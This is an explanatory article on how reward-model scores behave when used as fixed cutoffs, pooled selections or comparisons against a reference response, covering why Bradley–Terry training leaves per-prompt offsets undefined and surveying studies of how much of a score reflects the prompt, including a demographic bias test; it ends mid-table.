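# Reward-model scores as quality cutoffs and as comparisons with a reference response

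## What is a reward-model score, and what decisions is it used for?

A language model is a program that writes a response to a prompt, which may be a question, an instruction or a whole conversation so far. It picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield many responses of varying quality. Developers use a reward model to tell better responses from worse ones without paying a person to read each one. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the raw score, meant to track how good the response is for that prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, stress that the score depends only on the text, not on which language model wrote the response.

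Reward models became common as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this training method, a language model writes responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers now also use the scores for simpler tasks, such as choosing which of several answers to show a user or which responses to keep in a training set.

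### From human preferences to a number

Most reward models learn from preference data, in which each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that a person preferred. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected such data for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could mark a pair as having no valid response if both were so bad that naming a winner was pointless. Three to five people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three closest judgments, dropped pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or favored neither response overall, and ended with 7,118 pairs.

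It also discarded the "neither is valid" verdicts. This is reasonable when the aim is to learn which response is better, but the remaining comparisons don't show whether the better response was good enough to use. The separate ratings do give some information about that, but they are coarser than the comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

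To get from comparisons to scores, developers mostly rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recount, its original use was ranking competitors such as sports teams. Every team has a strength, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. With responses in place of teams, the rule is

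$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the raw scores of the two responses. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a coin toss. For a difference of 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.368, and 1/1.368 gives 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. For a difference of 3, $e^{-3}$ is about 0.050, and the prediction rises to 0.95. Scores of 4 and 3 give the same 73 percent as scores of −7 and −8, because the formula never uses a score by itself, and this leaves the zero point of the scale undefined.

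Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to build a reward model. Developers take an existing language model and add a small output layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into one number, the score. They score both the response a person preferred and the one the person rejected, and use the difference to calculate the probability of the person's choice. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 point higher, 0.05 if it scores 3 points higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Training changes the network to reduce the average loss, which in practice means raising the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

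A reward model usually cannot estimate a response's quality from its record of wins, as a sports league can with a team's strength, because a typical response in preference data is compared only once. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot leaderboard, where 130 models each took part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. The reward model therefore has to learn which features of a text go with winning and use them to predict scores for responses that nobody has compared.

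The percentages above also hold only if a model's gaps match how often people agree, and they may not. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user sanderland reported in *Interpretation of scores* that the gaps from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a publicly released reward model, were four to five times as large as those from other models trained with the same formula. In one example, an ordinary question about Sony's business plans, the response labelled worse scored 30 points higher. Taken literally, that gap implies a chance of less than one in ten trillion that a person would choose the response labelled better. The developers answered that the score has no upper or lower bound and that they had not rescaled it. The same gap can therefore imply different strengths of preference in different reward models.

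### Kinds of scorer

Not every scorer learns from pairs. The main kinds are these:

- Pairwise reward models learn from preference pairs, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Regression reward models learn to predict the rating that an annotator gave to a single response, such as a helpfulness of 3 on a scale from 0 to 4.
- Language-model judges are general-purpose language models that receive the prompt, the response and written grading instructions, and reply with a grade, for example from 1 to 10 in a template from *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026).

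Developers also combine training on ratings with training on pairwise comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained pairwise and regression models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model, using judgments of the same prompts and responses. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives the better of two responses to the same prompt a higher score. The best regression model got 93.0 percent and the best purely pairwise model got 92.7 percent. A combined model, which started from the regression model and continued with pairwise training, got 94.1 percent. In this test, the choice between ratings and pairs made little difference to how well the models ranked responses to the same prompt. RewardBench doesn't test whether scores are comparable between prompts, because it never compares responses to different prompts.

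### Four decisions

Whether that gap in the benchmark matters depends on what a developer does with the scores. Lambert gives a small made-up example, with five prompts and four responses to each:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prompt 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
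| Prompt 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

One way to use such a table is to keep the response with the highest score in each row. This is called best-of-n, where n is the number of responses sampled for each prompt. Companies use related methods in expensive tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each answer, and developers use best-of-n itself to pick one training example per prompt. Best-of-n compares scores only within a row. It also keeps a response from every row, even when all of them are bad, so on prompt 5 it keeps the response that scored 0.6 without checking whether 0.6 is good enough.

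A developer who wants such a check can set a cutoff and accept every response that scores, say, 0.7 or more. *FineInstructions* (2026), a method for generating training data, uses a cutoff to keep only examples that a judge model grades at 4 or 5 out of 5. A cutoff compares every score with the same fixed number. With a cutoff of 0.7, five responses in the table pass: one each for prompts 1, 2 and 4, two for prompt 3, and none for prompt 5.

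Pooled selection fixes how much data is kept instead of setting a minimum score. The developer ranks all twenty responses together by score, whatever their prompt, and keeps the top quarter. Here the top five happen to be the same five that passed the cutoff. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, study this decision at a more realistic size. In their main test, they pool four responses to each of 378 prompts and keep the highest-scoring 30 percent, or 454 responses.

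The developer's remaining option is to accept a response only if it beats a reference response to the same prompt. The reference might come from an older model or a human writer. *GRAM* (2025) defines the reward itself by how likely a response is to beat a reference. If response 1 in each row is the reference, seven of the other responses pass, and they are not the ones a cutoff would pick. A score of 0.5 is enough on prompt 2, where the reference has 0.4, while 0.7 fails on prompt 3, where the reference has 0.9. Like best-of-n, this method compares responses within a row, but it can reject every response in that row.

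Now add 0.35 to all four scores for prompt 5 and change nothing else. An amount like this, which raises or lowers every response to one prompt equally, is a prompt offset. The row becomes 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.95. Every difference within it is what it was before, so the Bradley–Terry formula makes exactly the same predictions about which of these responses people prefer. The decisions do not all come out the same:

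| Decision | What it compares | Before the offset | After the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on prompt 5 | Scores for one prompt | Response 4 wins | Response 4 wins |
| Cutoff at 0.7 | Each score with one number for all prompts | 5 accepted, none for prompt 5 | 8 accepted, 3 for prompt 5 |
| Pooled selection, top 5 | All scores with each other | None for prompt 5 | 2 for prompt 5, none for prompt 1 |
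| Beat the reference | Each score with the reference for its prompt | 7 accepted, 1 for prompt 5 | The same 7 |

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski make the same distinction. A shift shared by all responses to a prompt has no effect on a comparison within the prompt or on best-of-n, but it can change which responses pass a cutoff or are chosen in a pooled selection. Only these last two decisions compare scores across prompts. The cutoff does so indirectly, since it tests each response separately, but applying the same 0.7 cutoff to every prompt makes sense only if 0.7 represents about the same quality on each.

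A fixed cutoff requires more of the scores than pooled selection does. Adding 0.35 to all twenty scores, not just to one row, leaves their order unchanged, so pooled selection keeps the same five responses as at the start. However, fifteen responses now pass the 0.7 cutoff. Pooled selection requires the prompts to share a scale, wherever that scale begins. A fixed cutoff also requires a particular point on that scale to separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

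Some developers warn users not to compare scores across prompts. According to the documentation for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, the released version of the 94.1 percent model, a higher score means higher quality among responses to the same prompt, but "the same cannot be said" of responses to different prompts. Taken at face value, this warning rules out applying a single cutoff to all prompts and selecting from a pool of responses to different prompts. It still allows best-of-n selection and comparison with a reference response to the same prompt.

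If all the responses to one prompt score high, the scores may share a meaningless offset, or the responses may be better than those to other prompts, perhaps because the question was easy. Comparing against a reference response removes the offset, but it also removes a real difference in quality, which a developer choosing training data would want to keep. This raises two questions. The first is how far a raw score reflects absolute quality, as opposed to quality relative to other responses to the same prompt. The second is whether filtering against a reference picks better responses than filtering on the raw score.

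## Why does training on comparisons leave the zero point of the score undefined?

In the earlier example, adding 0.35 to every score for one prompt left the Bradley–Terry predictions unchanged. The same holds for a prompt offset of any size, on any number of prompts at once, so comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot be used to determine the offset.

To prove this, write $r(x,y)$ for the raw score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. Choose any function $c$ that depends only on the prompt, and build a second reward model by adding it:

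$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The value $c(x)$ is the prompt offset. It could be 5 for one prompt, −40 for another and 0 for all the rest. The two models then compare as follows:

1. **Differences.** For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, $r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$. The offset has gone.
2. **Loss.** The predicted probability of a person's choice is the sigmoid of that difference, so both models give every choice in the data the same probability. The loss depends only on those probabilities, so it is the same too.
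3. **Pairwise accuracy.** A model ranks a pair correctly if the preferred response scores higher, which means that the difference is positive. Both models get exactly the same pairs right.
4. **Best-of-n.** Which response scores highest again depends only on differences, so both models pick the same winner.
5. **Cutoff.** A response passes a cutoff $t$ under the second model if $r(x,y) + c(x) \ge t$, which is the same as $r(x,y) \ge t - c(x)$. Here nothing cancels. One cutoff for all prompts on the second model amounts to a different cutoff for each prompt on the original model.

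Since $c$ can be any function of the prompt, the comparisons are consistent with any set of per-prompt cutoffs. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason.

Ranking more than two responses at a time does not fix the zero point either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves this for annotators who rank a whole list of responses to one prompt. In the standard extension of Bradley–Terry to lists, the chance that a response comes next in the ranking is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all responses not yet ranked. Adding the same offset to every score multiplies the top and bottom of that fraction by the same number, so the chance does not change. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the ambiguity stays the same however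 much data of this kind is collected.

### An example with two prompts

Suppose three responses to prompt A score 6, 5 and 4, and three responses to prompt B score 2, 0.5 and −1. People have compared every pair within each prompt, and in each case they preferred the response with the higher score. The table shows what happens when offsets change:

| | Scores for A | Scores for B | Average loss | Kept at a cutoff of 3 |
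|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6, 5, 4 | 2, 0.5, −1 | 0.20 | All of A, none of B |
| Add 5 to B | 6, 5, 4 | 7, 5.5, 4 | 0.20 | All six |
| Subtract 5 from A | 1, 0, −1 | 2, 0.5, −1 | 0.20 | None |

All three models fit the comparisons equally well. A developer with only the original model might conclude that the responses to B are bad, but the comparisons contain no evidence for that. The comparisons would be the same if the responses to B were all excellent and the responses to A were all poor.

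Comparing responses to different prompts would help distinguish the two models. Sun and colleagues observe that the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. Someone could compare B's best response with A's worst and judge which answers its own prompt better. The original model predicts that A's response wins 88 percent of the time (4 against 2), while the model with 5 added to B predicts that B's wins 95 percent of the time (7 against 4), so enough of these judgments would favor one model over the other. Even then, adding 5 to all six scores would leave every prediction unchanged. Cross-prompt comparisons can put prompts on a shared scale, which pooled selection needs, but they can't show where on that scale acceptable responses begin.

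### Where the free offset causes trouble

The offset is harmless in RLHF. Developers usually penalize the language model for drifting too far from its starting point, and *Direct Preference Optimization* proves that, with this penalty, two reward models lead to the same best language model if they differ only by an offset that depends only on the prompt. Training can only move probability among responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 points to all their scores gives none of them an advantage.

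Problems start when developers combine scores that may have different offsets. Eisenstein and colleagues met this when they scored each response with several reward models, in the hope that one model's errors would not fool the others. A cautious way to combine the scores is to take the lowest. But if one of the models happens to have an offset of −10 on some prompt, its score will probably be the lowest for every response there, however pessimistic or optimistic the other models are. A median has a similar problem. The team therefore added a term to the loss,

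$$\eta \,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $\eta$ is a small positive number. It pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. In the example above, it would move A's scores to about 1, 0 and −1, and B's to about 1.5, 0 and −1.5.

This defines a zero point, but only by convention. Zero marks the middle of the responses that people compared for a prompt, whether those responses were good or bad. If all three responses to B were useless, a cutoff of 0.5 would still keep the best of them. Developers may not use the term, because it is optional and off by default in TRL, a widely used training library. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also describes a simpler practice: calculate a reward model's average score and subtract it from every score. That shifts the scores for all prompts by the same amount, so the differences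 between the prompts' offsets remain.

A real reward model reads the prompt and the response as one text, so its offset may depend on the response as well as the prompt. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider training data in which every response to an essay prompt is an essay. Any points the model gives for essay format go to all of those responses equally, so they cancel in the comparison just as a pure prompt offset would. They argue that average scores can then differ enormously between kinds of prompt.

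Unlike a pure offset, these extra points can change a ranking when a response has an unusual format. In one of the team's examples, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model ranks a technology article first, at −3.01, just ahead of an actual advertisement at −3.15. The gap is small and this is only one example, but it shows a limit of the proof, because points that cancelled throughout training may not cancel on a new response.

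### The size of a point also varies

Even a cutoff that works well on one reward model can't be reused on another, because a one-point difference may mean much more on one model's scale than on the other's. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found an extreme case while testing for gender bias. They scored pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as a technician telling a customer that "he" or "she" could pay with cash, and measured the gap in score for each of 60 occupations. The average size of the gap was 26.975 points for one public reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, more than 13,000 times the 0.002 points for another, ArmoRM-8B.

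Ghazaryan and Dönmez attribute the ratio to the models' scales and not to a real difference in bias. When they counted only which version each model preferred, ignoring the size of the gap, Eurus favored the female version in about 65 percent of pairs and ArmoRM in about 51 percent, so the models differ, but by far less than ten-thousandfold. Raising a cutoff by one point would make little difference on the Eurus scale if other gaps are as large as these, while on the ArmoRM scale one point is 500 times the average gap.

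Ghazaryan and Dönmez describe the scale as arbitrary up to a positive affine transformation, meaning that one can multiply all scores by a positive number and add a constant. This is true for anything that depends only on the order of the scores, but multiplying the scores changes the Bradley–Terry loss. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted agreement from 73 to 88 percent. If people actually agree 73 percent of the time, the doubled scores fit worse. Comparisons therefore give some information about the size of a point but none about the constant.

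In practice this information is often weak. Preference data usually has one verdict per pair, and a large network can learn to rank nearly all of its training pairs correctly. The loss on a correctly ranked pair keeps falling as the gap between its two scores grows, so training can keep stretching the scale. How far it stretches depends on the data and the length of training. This may partly explain the unusually large gaps that sanderland found in one Bradley–Terry model. Reward models trained by other methods produce scores in other units. ArmoRM, for instance, predicts 19 qualities of a response and combines them into one score.

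Researchers who work with several reward models usually rescale the scores first, but not every method removes an offset between prompts. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each model's scores so that the lowest in the whole dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With this method, the original scores for prompts A and B become 1, 0.86 and 0.71 for A, and 0.43, 0.21 and 0 for B. If 5 is first added to B's scores, the results are 0.67, 0.33 and 0 for A, and 1, 0.5 and 0 for B. The rescaled scores have a common range, but the offset still affects how A's scores compare with B's.

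*DARC* (2026), a method for choosing among candidate responses, uses a different rescaling when it combines several reward models. For each prompt, it subtracts the candidates' average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. With or without the added 5, the scores for A and B both become 1, 0 and −1. This removes the offset, but also any information about whether A's responses were better than B's.

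### How ratings fix the offset

For a regression reward model, the training data contains a target for every score and not just for the gaps. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the regression loss into two parts that show exactly where the offset comes in. Take one prompt with $n$ responses. Response $j$ has score $r_j$ and rating $h_j$, and its error is $e_j = r_j - h_j$. The average error $\bar{e}$ equals the average score minus the average rating, $\bar{r} - \bar{h}$. Then

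$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar{e})^2}_{\text{within-prompt error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\bar{r} - \bar{h})^2}_{\text{error in the mean}}$$

We can derive this by writing each $e_j$ as $(e_j - \bar{e}) + \bar{e}$ and squaring it. The cross terms $2\bar{e}(e_j - \bar{e})$ sum to zero because deviations from an average always do.

Adding an offset $c$ to every score for the prompt changes each error and the average error by $c$, so the within-prompt error stays the same. The error in the mean becomes $(\bar{r} + c - \bar{h})^2$, which is smallest when $c = \bar{h} - \bar{r}$, so only this offset minimizes the loss.

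Suppose annotators gave the three responses to prompt B ratings of 3, 2 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Scores for B | Within-prompt error | Error in the mean | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.5, −1 | 0.17 | 2.25 | 2.42 |
| 7, 5.5, 4 | 0.17 | 12.25 | 12.42 |
| 3.5, 2, 0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for all three rows, while the regression loss is clearly lowest for the last. If the annotators rated A's responses 4, 3 and 2, the best offset would likewise lower A's scores from 6, 5 and 4 to those ratings. A cutoff of 3 would then have a definite meaning, a predicted rating of at least 3, and would keep two responses to A and one to B.

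The target for the mean fixes the offset, but a developer can train on ratings without including that target. With two responses per prompt, the within-prompt error is a quarter of the squared difference between the two responses' errors, so it depends only on the gap in scores and the gap in ratings. A model that learns only from rating gaps leaves the offset as free as a Bradley–Terry model does. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained models with and without the mean target, and those with it did better at pooled selection.

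Labels that mark each response as good or bad also fix the offset. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained on such labels learns the log-odds that a response is good. A score of 0 then means a 50 percent chance of a "good" label, and a score of 2 means an 88 percent chance. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same sigmoid function, but a score of 2 in that model means only an 88 percent chance of beating a response to the same prompt that scores 0, and that response could be good or bad.

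Later training can also undo a fixed offset. Ratings tied the scores of NVIDIA's combined model to a scale, but the loss used in the pairwise training that followed didn't hold the offsets in place. NVIDIA's documentation warns against comparing scores across prompts, which is what one would expect after this sequence, although the company doesn't give a reason.

### What the proof leaves open

The offsets in a trained reward model need not be random. The proof concerns only what the loss can distinguish, and training produces one of the many networks that would fit equally well. That network computes all its scores with the same parameters, most of which come from a language model that had already learned a lot about text. To add exactly 5 to the scores for prompt B and nothing to the scores for similar prompts, the network would have to treat B as a special case, and training on this loss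 does not encourage that.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues accept the proof and conclude that the average score of a language model's responses to a prompt "need not be learnable even in principle", but they found they could predict it from the prompt. They offer two explanations, which they call speculation. Preference data typically covers many prompts with only a few responses to each, so a network may learn a single scale for all prompts because doing so makes it easier to generalize to new ones. Some responses, such as refusals to answer, may also get low scores whatever the prompt. If a refusal scores about −5 on every prompt, other scores have some meaning relative to that common point.

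A predictable offset could still be useless for a cutoff. A single cutoff may work well if the offset reflects how good the responses to a prompt are, even though training never enforced it, but it will favor essays over advertisements if the offset reflects the format that the prompt calls for. Both kinds of offset fit the comparisons equally well and give the same accuracy on a benchmark of same-prompt pairs, so researchers need to check the scores against quality judgments that are comparable between prompts to find out which kind a reward model has.

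## How much of a score reflects the prompt and not the response?

To measure this, researchers split each score in two. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, writes the score of response $i$ to prompt $x$ as

$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

where $\mu_x$ is the average score of the responses to that prompt and $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ is how far this response lies above or below that average. The variance of the scores, meaning their average squared distance from the overall mean, splits the same way: part of it is the variance of the prompt averages, and the rest is the variance of responses around the average for their own prompt. The between-prompt share is the variance of the prompt averages divided by the total.

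In the earlier example, the responses to prompt A score 6, 5 and 4, and those to prompt B score 2, 0.5 and −1. The prompt averages are 5 and 0.5. Each is 2.25 from the overall mean of 2.75, so the variance between prompts is 2.25², or 5.06. The variance of the responses around their own prompt's average is 0.67 for A and 1.5 for B, which averages 1.08. Differences between prompts therefore account for 5.06/6.15, or 82 percent, of the total variance. Adding 5 to every score for B changes the prompt averages to 5 and 5.5, and the share drops to 5 percent. Both sets of scores fit the comparisons equally well, so we can only find the share for a real reward model by measuring it.

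With only a few responses per prompt, the prompts' average scores also differ by chance. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski correct for this with a statistic called the intraclass correlation, which can be slightly negative when the prompt makes no difference.

### Two reasons for a low average

Suppose a reward model's scores average −2 when the prompt asks for a difficult proof and 3 when it asks for a birthday message. The proofs may contain mistakes while the messages are fine. The low average then correctly reflects quality, and a developer who filters with a cutoff wants to use that information. The reward model may also, or instead, give low scores to mathematical text whether it is right or wrong, so that the cutoff discards correct proofs and accepts mediocre birthday messages.

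To separate the prompt's effect on a score from the response's quality, researchers can compare each prompt's average score with quality labels. They can also keep the response fixed, change the prompt in ways that shouldn't affect the score, and check whether the score changes.

### Predicting the average before seeing a response

If prompt averages were arbitrary offsets, nobody could predict them for new prompts. Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested this with 4,000 prompts, 1,000 each from coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat. Five language models each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and the team averaged the reward-model scores of each set of 32. They then used an off-the-shelf tool to convert the text of each prompt into a list of 1,024 numbers. Using half of the prompts, they fitted a linear formula to predict the average score from those numbers alone, without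 any of the responses, and they tested it on the other half.

R² is the fraction of the variation in average scores that the predictions account for. For the reward model OpenAssistant-RM, it was between 0.46 and 0.59, depending on which language model wrote the responses. For two other reward models it was lower, at 0.29 to 0.45 and 0.22 to 0.44. All three were trained on pairwise comparisons, which do not constrain prompt offsets, yet their prompt averages were still partly predictable.

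Part of this success comes from distinguishing the four categories. Within a single category, R² for OpenAssistant-RM ranged from 0.19 to 0.50. For the other two reward models, it was often close to zero in mathematics and instruction following, and sometimes negative. A negative R² means the formula was less accurate than simply using the category's average.

Refusals that score low on every prompt are probably not the main explanation of the two the team offered, because in most categories the predictions worked without a large group of refusals driving them.

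Predictability alone does not explain why an average is low, but a second experiment gives some evidence that the averages contain more than an offset. It used the predictions to choose which of the five language models should answer each prompt. A pure prompt offset is the same for every language model, so it can't help with this choice. The predictions did help, and they forecast which of two language models would score higher about as well as classifiers trained directly on that question. Some of what the formula learned must therefore concern the responses, at least as the reward model scores them. The method also worked on multiple-choice exam questions, where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. These rewards don't come from a reward model that could be biased, so the prompt alone must contain some information about how well each language model will do.

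Wang and colleagues, whose advertising example illustrated prompt-template bias, estimate almost the same quantity and treat it as an error. They give the reward model a second output layer that learns to predict the average score for a prompt from the network's internal state at the end of that prompt. They then subtract this prediction from the response's score. In the advertising example, the reward model trained this way ranked the advertisement first, at −4.19, ahead of the technology article at −5.76. The new order must come from training the network with the extra layer, because the subtraction removes the same amount from every response to a prompt and so can't change their order.

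They assume that, once the bias is removed, different kinds of prompt should have similar average scores. This does not allow for prompts on which the responses really are worse. Hasanaliyev and colleagues assume nearly the opposite and treat the average score as a forecast of how well a language model will answer.

### Do the averages match quality?

Landesberg compared scores with reference labels on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four responses. GPT-5, a language-model judge rather than a trained reward model, scored each response from 0 to 100. The reference label for each response was between 0 and 1.

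Across all responses, the judge's grades correlated with the labels at 0.47. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both, the correlation fell to 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the grades and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. These figures imply that about 0.41 of the overall correlation comes from agreement about prompts and only 0.06 from agreement about responses to the same prompt.

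Landesberg focuses on best-of-n, for which agreement about prompts is useless. The judge's picks achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that perfect picks would have achieved. The results look better for a developer applying a cutoff, because the judge's prompt averages correlate with those of the labels at roughly 0.5. However, three of the four responses came from the same 70-billion-parameter model and the fourth from a larger relative, so quality probably varied less within prompts than it would in a more mixed collection. Landesberg also took the labels as given from an earlier dataset, so any prompt offset in them counts as quality here.

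Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured shares against human helpfulness ratings on two public datasets, HelpSteer and its successor HelpSteer2. Both use a scale from 0 to 4. The results differ sharply:

| Data | Responses per prompt | Between-prompt share of quality labels | Between-prompt share of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 2 | −0.01 | 0.34 to 0.64 (six reward models) |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 0.26 | 0.45 to 0.65 (eighteen reward models and judges) |
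| Landesberg's Chatbot Arena sample | 4 | 0.81 | 0.74 (GPT-5 as judge) |

On HelpSteer2, people's ratings of one response to a prompt don't help predict their ratings of the other, yet the reward models gave similar scores to responses that shared a prompt. This suggests that the scores reflect something other than quality, though the rating procedure may explain part of the discrepancy. Annotators rated the two responses one after the other, and seeing both may have encouraged them to rate one higher and the other lower, which would hide real differences in response quality between prompts.

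On HelpSteer, a single annotator rated each response independently. Random disagreement between annotators adds variation within prompts, which lowers the human share. Correcting for it raises the share from 0.26 to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of an annotator. The upper end of that range lies within the scorers' range, so the scorers' share may be only slightly higher than the human share on HelpSteer.

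The share of a score that reflects the prompt also doesn't show whether prompts with higher average scores have better responses. For the six reward models on HelpSteer, prompt averages correlated with average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Part of that could come from the reward models recognizing individual good responses, which would raise both averages. To exclude this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the average score of half of a prompt's responses with the average human rating of the other half. The correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. Human ratings of one half correlated with human ratings of the other at only 0.38, so the reward models came fairly close to predicting the other half's ratings as well as human ratings did. This is the best evidence here that a low prompt average often means worse answers.

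This does not hold in the same test on answers to Reddit posts, which used votes to measure quality. The correlations there were between 0.00 and 0.09, while votes on the two halves correlated at 0.54. But votes are a poor way to compare quality across posts, because answers to a widely seen post get more votes regardless of how good they are.

Scores and human ratings diverge more clearly on prompt length. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the 356 HelpSteer2 prompts with no earlier conversation and split them at the median length. All seventeen scorers they tested rated responses to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which could be due to chance. For ten of the seventeen scorers, the drop was clearly larger than the drop in human ratings.

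How a scorer is trained affects the size of the prompt part but doesn't remove it. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter language model in two ways, the average between-prompt share on HelpSteer2 was 0.54 with Bradley–Terry training and 0.33 with regression on ratings. This difference would be expected if ratings, unlike comparisons, constrain the offsets. Two recent language-model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 0.46 and 0.50, so judges that grade on a fixed scale also give similar grades to responses to the same prompt.

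### Changing the prompt and keeping the response

In the tests so far, different prompts came with different responses. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and scored the same responses again. On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share stayed between 0.44 and 0.59, even though the reward models no longer received the original prompts. Responses to the same prompt tend to share a subject and a format, which is apparently enough to make their scores similar, as in the essay example from Wang and colleagues.

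These remaining differences had little to do with quality. On HelpSteer, the correlation between prompt averages and average human ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 with the real prompts to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the fixed instruction. The averages track quality only when the reward models are given the actual prompt. The prompts with high averages also changed. For five of the six reward models, averages under the real prompt and under the fixed instruction correlated at 0.20 or less. The similar shares therefore don't show that the original differences between prompts came only from the look of the responses. Some of the change may also come from the unusual input, because the fixed instruction is an odd request to pair with most of these responses.

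The reverse test gives every prompt the same reply: "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." Modrzejewski and Radzikowski checked whether prompts on which this reply scored high also had high average scores for real responses. A prompt offset would produce a positive correlation. The correlation was 0.40 for the Tulu-3 reward model, −0.30 for DPA, and in between for the other four models. The prompt therefore affects the score of a generic reply for some models, but this effect is a poor guide to how the prompt affects the scores of substantive responses.

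Pairing responses with randomly chosen wrong prompts lowered scores by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations. In 88 to 99 percent of cases, a response scored higher with its own prompt than with any of four wrong ones, against 20 percent by chance. Whether a response fits its prompt therefore affects the score far more than anything else in this test. But among the wrong prompts, where no response fits, changing the prompt moved the score about as much as changing the response. The variation from changing the prompt is close to a strict prompt offset, because it depends on which prompt a response is paired with and not on whether the response answers it.

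Some prompt-swap tests can't detect an offset because they examine the gap in score between two responses. The gap changes if a wrong prompt lowers one response's score more than the other's, but not if it lowers both by the same amount. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski place *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao and colleagues, 2025) among these tests.

Rewording a prompt should not change a good scorer's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had a language model write three paraphrases of each prompt, and a second model judged that 90 percent of them preserved the task. Scores changed by an average of 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations in either direction. If scores follow a normal distribution and the cutoff keeps 30 percent of them, shifts of this size would move roughly 4 to 8 percent of all responses across the cutoff.

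Paraphrases mostly add noise, but Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, found a shift in a consistent direction. They built pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a person is described as black or white, or as female or male. They kept the pairs where this difference should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the team scored each response under both versions of the prompt with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, one of the six reward models in the HelpSteer tests. They used only responses with no demographic wording to change, so the response text was identical under both prompts.

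The same response scored 0.243 points higher on average under the white version than under the black one, and 0.236 points higher under the male version than under the female one. The white version had the higher score in 69.0 percent of comparisons and the male version in 73.8 percent. Responses might simply suit the prompt for which the language model wrote them, so the team separated the results by origin:

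| Responses written for | Gain from the white or male version |
|---|---|
| White version | 0.331 |
| Black version | 0.153 |
| Male version | 0.379 |
| Female version | 0.088 |

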